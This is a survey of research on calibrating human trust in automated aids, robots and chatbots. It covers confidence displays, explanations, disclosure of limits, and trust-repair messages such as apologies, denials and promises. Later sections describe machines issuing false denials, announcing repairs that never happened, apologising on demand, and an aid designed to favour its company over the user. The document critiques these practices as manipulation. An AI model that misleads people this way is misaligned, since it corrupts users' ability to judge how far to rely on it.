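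*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army, sorts what a display can show about an agent into three levels. An agent here is a robot or program that chooses some of its own actions. The levels follow Mica Endsley's account of how people keep track of a changing situation, in which they perceive what is there, understand what it means and project what will happen next.

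Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasons, including any constraints it has considered. Level 3 covers its forecast of what will happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty in that forecast. Chen and colleagues also put the agent's known limits in level 3, but limits should have a separate place on the screen because they apply to many cases, not just the one being forecast. An aid may display high confidence in a case that it handles badly, and then only a statement of its limits would warn the operator.

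Suppose the aid that works less well in fog advises a ship's officer on avoiding collisions. Its display might include:

| Information | Level | Example | Question it helps the officer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 1 | Tracking one ship. Advises a turn to starboard. | What is it about to do? |
| Reasons | 2 | The other ship is crossing from the right. | Has it missed something I know? |
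| Expected outcome | 3 | The ships will pass half a mile apart. Chance that this is right: 60%. | Should I act on this advice? |
| Known limits | 3 | Often misses small boats in fog. | When should I look for myself? |

A display doesn't always need every level. In Endsley's account each stage builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues point out that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. What to show also depends on the cause of the problem. A signaller who cannot predict the automation needs to see its next action and perhaps its reasons, while an operator who has missed a drop in reliability needs a confidence figure that falls when reliability does.

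A good display should make an operator trust an unreliable agent less, so Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to raise trust.

Pictures can show much of this information. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, an operator chooses which unmanned vehicle to send to a target. The vehicles that would arrive soonest have the largest icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle.

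### Pilots who could see an aid's confidence

Ice can make an aircraft stall by stopping its wings or tail from producing enough lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

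Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The reversals matter because a pilot who has followed wrong advice can still recover by abandoning it in time. If the aircraft responds badly and the aid's confidence is low, the pilot has two reasons to suspect the advice. But a count of stalls does not show how often pilots followed wrong advice at first, because some may have rejected it at once and others only after it failed. The participants were also instructors, who could probably recognise a failing response and think of another. A less experienced pilot might see the same low confidence figure and not know what else to try.

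Other experiments in Chen and colleagues' review support the same conclusion. In one, Rovira and colleagues used colours to mark how reliable each piece of background information was, with green for fully reliable, yellow for partly reliable and red for poor. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who had these colours than among people using the same kind of aid without them.

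### When an aid shows 90% and is right 70% of the time

A confidence figure can do harm if it is wrong. Suppose an operator working alone is right 80% of the time, and an aid is right 70% of the time but shows 90% confidence with every answer. An operator who believes the figure will follow the aid and get 70 answers right in 100, ten fewer than they would have got alone.

Correcting the figure to 70% would prevent this loss but would not make the aid useful. The aid is useful only if the figure is higher when the aid is more likely to be right. The table compares four displays for the same operator. In each case, the aid is right 70% of the time overall, and the operator follows it whenever the displayed figure is above 80%.

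| What the display shows | How often the aid is right | What the operator does | Right answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 70% | Always follows it | 70 |
| 70% every time | 70% | Never follows it | 80 |
| 90% in half the cases, 50% in the rest | 90% and 50% | Follows it when it shows 90% | 85 |
| 95% in half the cases, 85% in the rest | 90% and 50% | Always follows it | 70 |

The display that shows 95% and 85% ranks the cases correctly, but its figures are too high. Engineers could fix it by relabelling 95% as 90% and 85% as 50%, which would give the operator 85 right answers. They cannot do the same for the aid that always shows 90%, because its display does not separate good answers from bad ones.

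To check whether a display needs correcting, engineers can collect past cases in which it showed the same confidence figure. If an aid showed 90% in 200 cases and was right in 140 of them, the figure should have been 70%. With that many cases, chance would seldom shift the result by more than about six percentage points. The engineers should repeat this check for each set of working conditions.

An AI may also be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. The skin-lesion system that Ventura and colleagues used therefore gave two scores out of 100: one for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and a reliability score for how closely the case resembled the training data. A case could score 98 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability. Someone who looked only at the 98 would take the AI's answer as nearly certain, although the low reliability score was a strong reason for caution.

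A display can become misleading after people have learned to use it. In the visual search task that Lebiere and colleagues modelled, the display could show how many sensors had supplied data and how old the data were. People learn what such cues mean by seeing how well the automation performs when those cues appear. Lebiere and colleagues warn that an attacker could make the automation's advice worse without changing the cues, so users would still find the display reassuring. A sensor fault or a bad software update could have the same effect.

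Even an accurate confidence figure may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) treat accuracy and trust calibration as separate outcomes in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Trust can become better calibrated without decisions becoming more accurate. Suppose, for example, that fog reduces the operator's own accuracy to 60%, the same as the aid's. An operator who sees a figure of 60% then knows exactly how far to trust the aid but still has no better answer. They benefit only if they can do something else, such as slow down or ask a colleague.

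### Percentages, ranges and colours

People often misread probabilities, especially very high or very low ones. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues note that the same change looks much larger when expressed as odds, which rise from 19:1 to 99:1.

The reviewed research does not establish one best format for showing confidence. Some experimenters found that people reasoned better with frequencies, such as "one in 20", while others found that frequencies did not correct the usual mistakes. In a study of bets on basketball games, people sometimes chose worse with numerical probabilities than with words. In a study of automated air traffic control, Bass and colleagues drew the range of uncertainty around the automation's planned speed and heading. This helped more than a single probability,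 even one accompanied by an explanation of the estimate.

Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare percentages, and training people to interpret extreme values. They also suggest that military displays state the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when they think about losses. Stating the chance of success suits a commander choosing between plans better than an operator whose job is to catch an aid's mistakes. Telling the operator that the aid's advice is "95% likely to succeed" could draw attention away from the one case in 20 they need to find.

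### Explanations that made all advice more convincing

An explanation is meant to show why an AI gave a particular answer. For example, a program that classifies a film review as favourable might highlight the words that most influenced the result. Users see these explanations with the advice, before anyone knows whether the advice is right, so they serve a different purpose from explanations offered after a failure.

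Early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that this had happened only where the AI alone outperformed both the people and the best human-AI team. They therefore ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help improved performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

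Arithmetic alone can account for the difference between the early results and these. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the person and the AI disagree in 30 cases out of 100. Suppose also that an explanation persuades the person to switch to the AI's answer in an extra fifth of those cases, whether or not the AI is right.

| | AI right, person wrong | Person right, AI wrong | Effect of the extra switches |
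|---|---|---|---|
| AI is 90% accurate, person 70% | 25 cases | 5 cases | Corrects 5 answers and spoils 1 |
| Both are 80% accurate | 15 cases | 15 cases | Corrects 3 answers and spoils 3 |

The explanation is equally persuasive in both rows and doesn't help the person spot errors. It still raises the score by four points with the stronger AI, and a researcher who looked only at the score could mistake that gain for better judgement.

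An explanation may influence people's answers without making them more confident. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice slightly raised participants' confidence, but found no evidence that explanations raised it further.

In a 2026 survey, Rehman found a modest link between how well people thought an AI explained itself and how well they felt they understood it. The link was stronger among people who knew more about AI. He did not test their actual understanding, which he notes users may overestimate. He also cites research in which explanations helped mainly when they let people verify the AI's output.

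### Reasons that operators could check

Giving reasons did help in one military experiment. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had 60 people guide a simulated convoy through a city while watching camera feeds for enemies. When danger appeared on the planned route, a program called RoboLeader recommended a detour. It did so six times in each of three missions, and two of the six recommendations were wrong. Participants also received messages from a commander, some of which confirmed or ruled out activity along the route.

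One group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation. Another also saw the reason for it, and the last group saw the reason and how many hours old the information was. These were the average results:

| | Recommendation only | With a reason | With a reason and the information's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
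| Correct choices, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Trust score | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Adding a reason cut the over-reliance rate from 54% to 19%, and participants did not reject significantly more correct recommendations. A remedy should have this selective effect, unlike the general rise in acceptance that Bansal and colleagues found. Participants probably improved because they could compare the stated reason with the commander's messages. If RoboLeader's reason was to avoid a threat that the commander had just ruled out, they had grounds to refuse.

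The group with the fewest wrong acceptances also gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust score, though scores overlapped considerably between groups. Lower trust was reasonable because the program was wrong a third of the time.

Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think it made the situation ambiguous. A four-hour-old report may be out of date or still true, and operators can't tell which from its age alone. If the necessary data are available, a display could avoid this by converting age into something operators can use, such as the chance that the threat is still there.

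In a second experiment, participants also had information about the proposed detour. The agent's reasons then made little difference to how often people accepted wrong recommendations, and differences between individuals mattered more. Operators who can already see what they need to judge a recommendation may gain little from reading the agent's reasons. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), a summary of this research, concludes that operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent. However, adding the information's age caused a setback, so this does not hold for every extra detail.

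### Telling people about limits

A designer could describe a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues tried this with their skin-lesion AI in October 2025. One group received no example predictions. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. A final group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion.

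Only this last disclosure reliably affected calibration, and only in people's ratings of individual cases. Ventura and colleagues compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that learned about the weakness differed significantly from the group without examples on three measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The introductory information explained only about 3% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched performance, far less than the set of cases each person happened to see.

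The effect may have been small partly because participants learned that the AI was fragile but not which of its 15 predictions to doubt. They could not rotate a photograph to see whether the answer changed. A warning beside a blurred photograph would be easier to act on than a general statement about blur, and an interface that altered the image and showed how much the prediction changed would be better still. The experiment did not test either design.

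Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. They never learned the true diagnoses, so they could not tell which predictions had been wrong. A display for regular users should report outcomes when they become known, because seeing more cases teaches people little about accuracy without the answers. Participants only rated the AI and did not decide what to do about a lesion, so the experiment measured trust, not reliance.

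Openness about bias may work better than some other disclosures. In an experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues, 160 people estimated the calories in plates of food with an AI agent's help. They showed appropriate trust more often when the agent was open about possible bias in its data or methods than when it was honest about its ability or described how it reached its estimate. A statement about bias can tell people where to expect errors. If an agent says it learned mostly from European dishes, for example, users have reason to doubt its estimate for laksa but can still accept its estimate for pasta.

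### Language models that express doubt or cite sources

A language model's answer can serve as a display when it includes a statement of uncertainty or cites a source. The lessons from confidence figures and explanations should partly apply here. Statements of uncertainty help if they appear mainly with wrong answers, and citations help if readers can use them to check the claims.

Suppose two models each give 100 answers, get 80 right and mark 20 as doubtful. A user checks every doubtful answer, catches any errors among them and accepts the other 80.

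| | Errors among the 20 doubtful answers | Errors among the 80 confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt unrelated to accuracy | 4 | 16 (20%) |
| Doubt mostly on wrong answers | 12 | 8 (10%) |

Both models express doubt equally often, and their users make the same number of checks, but users of one model find three times as many errors. A model that added "I may be wrong" to all 100 answers would not help its users choose which to check. Even with the better model, one confident answer in ten is wrong. Users who come to rely on its expressions of doubt may stop checking its confident answers, much as operators relax when an alarm is silent.

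People may also interpret words such as "probably" differently. One person may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%, which matters if the decision depends on the difference. A percentage is more exact, but it needs the same testing as any other confidence figure.

Citations are closer to the reasons in Wright and colleagues' experiment, since they point to evidence outside the model. They work only if the user reads the source. A cited source may not exist, as early users of ChatGPT discovered, or may not support the claim. References could also make an answer look better supported to someone who opens none of them, just as explanations made wrong advice more convincing. A model can make checking easier by showing, next to the claim, the exact passage it relied on.

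A trial of citations should record how many sources people open, how often they accept wrong answers, and how often they reject correct ones. If only the people who read the sources accept fewer wrong answers, then citations do little to help people who don't have time to read them.

### The cost of reading a display

Every item on a display takes time to read. If reading a reason takes five seconds and an operator receives 120 recommendations an hour, reading the reasons takes ten minutes of each hour. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as displays show more. They suggest combining related information in one graphic and having the system do some of the operator's calculations, such as working out the chance of success.

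A display that combines too much information can also be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that used panels of different colours and positions to show five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. They think that users would struggle to remember all the combinations and that two quite different warnings could look almost the same.

Laboratory tests can hide how much time and attention it takes to read a display. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, and then the simulation paused until they decided. A real convoy would keep moving while its commander read the reasons. Designers should therefore test a display at working speed, with the operator's other tasks running, and measure whether performance on those tasks drops. They may also reduce the demand on attention by showing some cues only when the operator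 seems to be relying on the automation too much or too little.

### Failures that a display cannot cure

When an aid misses an event, it gives no advice about it, so there is no confidence figure to alert the user. The display would need to show other information, such as a blocked sensor or an area the aid is not monitoring. It could also show readings from an independent instrument, but people would still have to look at them, and Skitka's students often failed to do so.

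Operators may also reject wrong advice and still choose badly. Chen and colleagues list this separately from misuse and disuse because the operator was right to distrust the advice but chose a wrong alternative. These operators need practice at the task itself, which a clearer display would not replace.

Sometimes operators understand the system but cannot act on what they know. A Patriot crew might see that an identification is doubtful but have no time to stop the launch. A clerk whose employer requires them to use an AI summary cannot disregard it, however low its confidence is. These cases call for a change to the controls or the rules.

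Even a perfect display of the aid's confidence would not correct an operator's inflated view of their own accuracy. Ventura and colleagues cite work that considers both the AI's and the person's chance of being right. A display based on this idea could show the operator's tested accuracy on similar cases beside the aid's figure, though the operator would have to accept a lower number than they expected.

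## What the machine can say after a failure: apologies, explanations, denials and promises

After a system fails, designers can have it comment on what went wrong, in the hope of winning back trust. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) brings together scattered research on apologies, explanations, denials and promises from robots (HRI stands for human–robot interaction). The sample sentences below come from *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), in which a simulated hospital robot had failed to deliver medicine. The last column follows *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023).

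| Strategy | Sample sentence | Content | Proposed way of raising trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry for the mistake." | Regret | The person forgives |
| Explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." | The cause of the failure | The person learns something |
| Denial | "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery." | Rejection of blame | The person comes to believe something, often false |
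| Promise | "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." | Commitment to do better | The person looks ahead and forgets the failure |

Only explanations work by giving people accurate information about the system. The other three could raise trust without helping anyone predict the next failure.

### From job candidates to a taxi dispatcher

The idea comes from research on trust between people. In 2004, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks showed participants videos of job candidates whose references had accused them of filing a tax return incorrectly. The accusation suggested that the candidate lacked either competence or integrity, defined as adherence to principles that other people accept. The candidate then apologised or denied the accusation. Apologies repaired trust better than denials when the accusation concerned competence, but denials worked better when it concerned integrity.

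A likely reason is that people believe someone who admits to an arithmetic mistake can learn to do better, but take an admission of cheating as confirmation that the person is willing to cheat.

In 2018, de Visser, Pak and Shaw proposed a framework for building trust repair into machines. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (Pak and Rovira, 2023) builds on it to explain why repairs work in some experiments but not in others.

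Quinn (2018), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, tested whether Kim's pairing holds for automation. He analysed results from 65 students who played taxi drivers. They had up to ten seconds to choose each customer while watching another panel for a call sign. An automated aid called TED ranked the customers by distance and estimated fares and traffic. It worked in 80% of trials, and a message followed each failure.

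In competence failures, TED had done the job badly, for example by missing a traffic jam. In integrity failures, it had put someone else's interests first, for example by sending a fare to a driver with a better rating to help the company's reputation. Each student completed 200 trials with each kind of failure. Half the students saw only apologies and the rest only denials. Their average trust ratings, out of 100, were:

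| TED's response | After competence failures | After integrity failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Denial | 66.8 | 71.2 |

Students who saw apologies trusted TED significantly more after competence failures than after integrity failures, as Kim's results would suggest. Students who saw denials showed no significant difference, so Quinn confirmed only the apology half of the pairing. Every group received either apologies or denials, so the experiment can't show whether either repaired trust. Each student also saw about 40 of them in each block of trials, which is very different from hearing one apology after one mistake.

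It's also unclear whether the students saw the integrity failures as a matter of integrity. Quinn asked the first 20 participants about this and found no sign in their answers that the type of failure affected their belief in TED's integrity. The students may have seen both types only as lost fares.

### What a lack of integrity means in a machine

Designers can give a machine priorities that conflict with the user's, even though the machine itself has no temptation to cheat. If they programmed TED to favour the company's reputation, it will do so again after apologising. Knowing about this priority would help a driver predict which fares TED will give away. This kind of failure damages trust in the system's purpose, and better performance at the same task will not remove the conflict.

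Explaining a deliberate choice may not fully restore trust. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) reports an experiment in which explaining an error repaired people's belief in their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. Explaining a deliberate choice repaired only their belief in the partner's ability, probably because the explanation confirmed that the partner meant to do it. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

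Denial has worked less well for robots than Kim's experiment would suggest. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a robot's denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation after both competence and integrity violations. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on detecting and repairing robot failures, cites research in which denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing, while apologies in which the robot accepted the blame did better. A job candidate can deny an unproven accusation, but someone who has just watched a robot drop a box knows that its denial is false.

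Compensation means making up for the loss, as TED could have done by refunding the fare. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), people worked online with a robot that repeatedly violated their trust. Compensation was the most effective repair, increasing both trust and willingness to work with the robot again. It also gives the user something of value, which is a reason to prefer it to an apology. But a refund does not make the next failure less likely, so the extra trust may still be undeserved.

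### Apologising at the next decision

Quinn's students rated their trust after a block of trials, so his experiment does not show when a message has the most effect. Robinette, Howard and Wagner studied timing in 2015, using an online simulation in which a robot guided people during an emergency. After the robot failed, it gave an apology or a promise, either immediately or just before people decided whether to follow it again. Other participants received an explanation at that later point. The later messages increased reliance on the robot, but the immediate ones did not.

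Pak and Rovira suggest that the immediate messages worked at first, but their effect wore off before the researchers measured it. Alternatively, a message may matter most when people are making the decision it concerns. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by independently varying the time from the failure to the message and the time from the message to the next decision.

A message that arrives just before a decision can also do the most harm. People following a robot out of a burning building have little time to check its directions, and an apology gives them no evidence that those directions are now correct. If designers have only a few seconds of someone's attention, they could use them to give a relevant fact, such as whether the robot has a map of that floor.

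*When Robots Say No* (2025) tested explanations given earlier, during the violation itself. This timing could help when the robot has a good reason for its behaviour. If a robot stops because a child is in its path and says so at once, a person may never conclude that it has broken down.

### Repeated errors and broken promises

Apologies may become less believable with repetition. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert tested trust repairs with a robot that made three errors and commented after each. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported that none of the four strategies fully restored trust after three errors. According to the summary in *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies, explanations and promises lost their power to restore belief in the robot's ability and integrity as its errors accumulated.

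*When Robots Say No* points out that the errors may have come too close together for trust to recover in between. A full recovery also may not have been warranted. Three failures in a short session are good evidence that a robot is unreliable, and people would have been ignoring that evidence if an apology had returned their trust to its original level. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a new task before anyone tries to repair trust in it, and warns that it may otherwise lose trust that it cannot regain.

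People may also accept an apology without changing their view of the robot's work. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot responded to its errors with facial expressions and speech. Its ratings for communication recovered strongly, but those for competence recovered only partly. After as few as two errors, people became less willing to give the robot more work. Optimistic participants accepted a single error whether or not the robot apologised, while pessimistic ones wanted to see it correct the problem. If this pattern holds generally, apologies may have little effect on either group.

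In *Robots who goof*, Thomas reports an experiment in which promises did better than apologies or denials at making a robot seem honest and well-meaning. But a promise carries an extra risk if the robot fails again. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites a study in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it failed following a simpler attempt to repair trust. A broken promise gives the person two reasons to trust the robot less: it has failed again, and its assurance was false.

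After a failure, a robot may promise that the failure will not happen again. If nobody fixes the cause, how soon the robot breaks that promise depends on how reliable it is. The table shows its chance of keeping the promise, assuming each delivery is equally likely to fail.

| Success rate | No failure in the next 10 deliveries | No failure in the next 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
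| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Even a robot that succeeds 95% of the time will very likely break this promise within 50 deliveries. Designers would do better to have the robot promise something they can control. A robot that has mixed up two rooms could promise to ask people to confirm the room number before each delivery, and they could see whether it did.

### How much difference repair makes

Trust often recovers through good performance alone, so a rise in trust after an apology doesn't show that the apology caused it. In Guo's block-building experiment, every participant got both the spoken repair and another correct round, so we can't tell how much the words contributed. Researchers need a comparison group in which the robot fails in the same way but offers no spoken repair.

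Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis *Repairing Trust in Robots?* (2025) combines the results of 22 experiments with 3,763 participants to compare each repair strategy with no repair. On average, the strategies raised trust by a small but statistically significant amount. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the strategies had limited success in restoring people's belief that the robot was trustworthy. In Hindi's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (2025), Esterwood calls the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and thinks the field needs to change direction.

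With thousands of participants, researchers can detect effects too small to matter much to a designer. By a common convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary. Quinn's trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so a small effect would be roughly four points on his 100-point scale. A person who received a repair of that strength would report higher trust than a person who received none about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the repair had no effect.

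A small average effect could still hide large effects in particular conditions. Two years earlier, Pak and Rovira had argued that a meta-analysis might be premature because there were few studies and they tested very different repairs. If a detailed explanation helps and an implausible denial does harm, averaging the two will understate the benefit of the explanation. However, even the best strategies in the meta-analysis did not reliably restore trust, so anyone who wants to rely on them needs to know in advance when they will work.

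### Repair as persuasion

Pak and Rovira offer a way to predict this. They treat trust repair as persuasion, since trust is an attitude and the message tries to change it. Their model adapts the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo published in 1986 to explain why the same message persuades some people and not others. It describes two routes to persuasion:

| | Central route | Peripheral route |
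|---|---|---|
| What persuades the person | Relevant information about the cause of the failure | A show of regret, politeness or another simple cue |
| Typical message | Detailed explanation | Apology or denial |
| What the person needs | Time, motivation and the ability to think it through | Little effort |
| How long the repair lasts | Longer | Briefly |
| Effect of repeating it | Strengthens the repair | Weakens the repair |

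The route to persuasion depends on the person as well as the message. A busy operator may hear a detailed explanation but take in only that the robot sounds sorry, and so be persuaded by the peripheral route. If a self-driving car swerves and apologises without saying why, a driver who can see the pothole it avoided can supply the explanation, so even the bare apology may lead to lasting trust.

This model fits some of the conflicting results. Lyons, Hamdan and Vo showed people videos of a robot behaving unexpectedly, and only a detailed explanation repaired trust. The viewers had nothing else to do, so they could think about the explanation. Xu and Howard had people drive in a simulator with unreliable automated assistance, and an emotional apology seemed to help more than an explanation, although the differences were not statistically significant. The drivers were busy, which should favour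 the peripheral route.

The model fits less well with an experiment by Kohn and colleagues, who tested ten repair strategies using videos of self-driving cars. A simple apology raised trust more than no repair, but an explanation had no clear effect. Pak and Rovira had classified that explanation as rich in information, and they suggest it may have failed because it gave too little detail about the violation. That may be so, but if researchers can decide how informative a message was after they see its effect, hardly any result could count against the model. Pak and Rovira acknowledge that their readings of past studies are highly speculative.

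A fairer test would make these judgements beforehand. Researchers could give people a detailed explanation or a bare apology, keep half of each group busy, and measure trust immediately and a week later. The model predicts that the explanation will produce lasting trust only in people who had time to think about it. If busy people were still just as persuaded a week later, the model would be wrong about workload.

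### The hospital delivery robots

The robot-delivery study, which Rovira co-wrote, uses the model's categories. Sixteen people each completed 60 trials in an online hospital simulation. In each trial, they could send a robot to deliver medicine by itself or steer it by remote control, and they also had a counting task. A robot working alone succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The long explanations also described a remedy, such as a staff member cleaning a smudged camera.

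Mangalindan and colleagues did not observe trust directly. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers an unseen state from a sequence of actions. It assumes that trust is either high or low, and estimates how likely each event is to change it:

| What happened | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
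| Failure and short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure and long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure and denial | 88% | 0% |

The long explanation was the most likely message to restore low trust, consistent with Pak and Rovira's model. Denial best preserved high trust, even though it is classed as a weak, peripheral strategy in the model. The study did not measure how long either effect lasted, so it could not test the model's main prediction. A successful delivery was twice as likely to restore trust as the best message was.

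These percentages are rough. If participants sent the robot out alone in two thirds of trials, they saw about 160 failures in total, or 40 for each message. The difference between 10% and 4% could then depend on a handful of decisions. No group saw the robot fail without giving a message, so trust might have held up just as well without one. Participants' own trust ratings rose and fell with the model's estimates, which is some reason to think that the estimates reflected trust.

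The scoring system raises a more basic problem. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully by itself and lost 100 when it failed. They earned 30 whenever they steered it themselves. On average, sending the robot out alone therefore earned

75% × 50 − 25% × 100 = 12.5 points,

less than half of what they could earn by steering it. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to be worth sending alone. Steering took effort that the score left out, but for anyone trying to maximise their score, as the instructions asked, low trust was the better state.

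When trust was high, participants sent the robot alone on every simple delivery and averaged 12.5 points per delivery. When trust was low, they did so 51% of the time, which works out at about 21 points. A message that repaired their trust would have lowered their score by more than eight points per simple delivery.

### Apologies from chatbots

Chatbots apologise often, and they can vary the wording to suit the mistake. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to compare three kinds of apology for three common errors. Depending on the scenario, a chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked solving problems, invented a reference, or got the time of a booking wrong. The rote apology was only "I'm sorry." The explanatory apology added the cause, and the empathic one acknowledged the harm to the user. The same correction followed all three.

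People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but after the biased career advice they favoured the empathic apology, and after the invented reference they had no clear preference. They were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented reference.

The study measured which apology people liked, which may not be the one that would lead them to trust the chatbot appropriately. In the explanatory apology for the invented reference, for example, the chatbot says it makes mistakes because it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. It then offers another reference, which the user in the scenario accepts with thanks. If the explanation is true, the new reference could be invented too, so the user should look it up.

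A chatbot's explanation may also be wrong. A language model can produce a plausible account of its mistake the same way it produced the mistake, and users can rarely check what happened inside it. An explanation that points to outside evidence is more useful. For the booking, the chatbot could show the time in both time zones next to the confirmation email.

Apologies are also a poor guide to accuracy if a chatbot apologises whenever a user objects. Suppose users challenge 100 answers, 60 wrong and 40 right, and the chatbot apologises for all of them. Users who take an apology as an admission of error will reject 40 correct answers. If the chatbot apologised for 50 of the wrong answers and only five of the right ones, 91% of the answers it apologised for would be wrong. Researchers could count unnecessary apologies the way they count false alarms.

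It is unclear how much it helps for a machine to express human-like regret. Ashktorab and colleagues found that many participants described chatbots as programs without emotions or responsibility. They also cite an experiment by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents did better by blaming something external. That finding might help a designer win back trust, but what the machine blames should depend on what caused the error.

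### When repair becomes manipulation

Designers can defend trust repair by pointing to the harm that disuse causes. A person who overreacts to one error may reject a good system for a long time, and benefits if an accurate message shortens that period. But the same words could restore trust in a system that doesn't deserve it, as some of the explanations did in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues.

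Whether a message is manipulative depends on more than its wording. Suppose engineers find and fix the cause of half of a robot's failures, and the robot then succeeds 95% of the time. When they can't find the cause, it continues to succeed 75% of the time. One company has its robot announce a repair only when the engineers have made one, while another has its robot announce a repair after every failure.

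| What the engineers did | Actual success rate | Expected by a user of the honest robot | Expected by a user who believes the other robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the cause | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Found no cause | 75% | 75% | 95% |

Both robots give the same message after a genuine repair, but only the honest robot's message helps people tell whether a robot has been repaired. Under the other company's practice, users over-trust the robot by 20 points after half of its failures. Trust repair becomes manipulation when a designer chooses a message because it raises trust, whether or not it is true.

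Mangalindan and colleagues hope to use their model to manage trust in real time, so its goal will matter. By their estimates, a program that aimed only for high trust would issue denials to people who still trusted the robot and long explanations to those who had lost trust, regardless of what had gone wrong. They advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that was at fault, but accept truthful ones.

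Even a truthful denial can mislead. Suppose a robot goes to the wrong room and correctly says that the hospital's records were wrong. Its navigation may deserve as much trust as before, but if the records are wrong for one delivery in four, a quarter of patients will still not get their medicine. The nurse needs to know how often deliveries fail for any reason, including errors outside the robot.

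If Pak and Rovira are right, false explanations are more dangerous than empty apologies. A detailed account of a repair that never took place could persuade an attentive person for a long time, while an apology's effect would soon fade. Companies should therefore have to back their explanations with evidence from the system's records, especially when those explanations encourage people to resume a risky use.

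Designers can test a message by using it with both a reliable and an unreliable version of the same system and checking whether it increases reliance only on the reliable one.

For the aid that works badly in fog, a useful message after an error might be: "Fog blocked my camera. In fog, four in ten of my answers are wrong. Check the radar before you turn." This would give an operator who had stopped using the aid a reason to return to it in clear weather, and one who trusted it everywhere a reason to be careful in fog. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* similarly recommends that robots support their words with evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace or a confidence score, and let people verify the result.

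## Checks, user control and cues that adapt to the person

Apologies and explanations change what people hear about a system. Designers can also change how people receive its advice. They can make people answer before they see the advice, let people adjust it, or show a warning only when someone seems to rely on the system too much. These remedies apply at the moment of decision, so people don't have to remember what they learned in a training course. However, they interrupt the work, and the adaptive ones need a program that can tell good reliance from bad.

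### Forced checks

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and prompts people to think. In medicine, it might be a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argue that people seldom examine each explanation an AI gives and instead form a general view of how competent it is.

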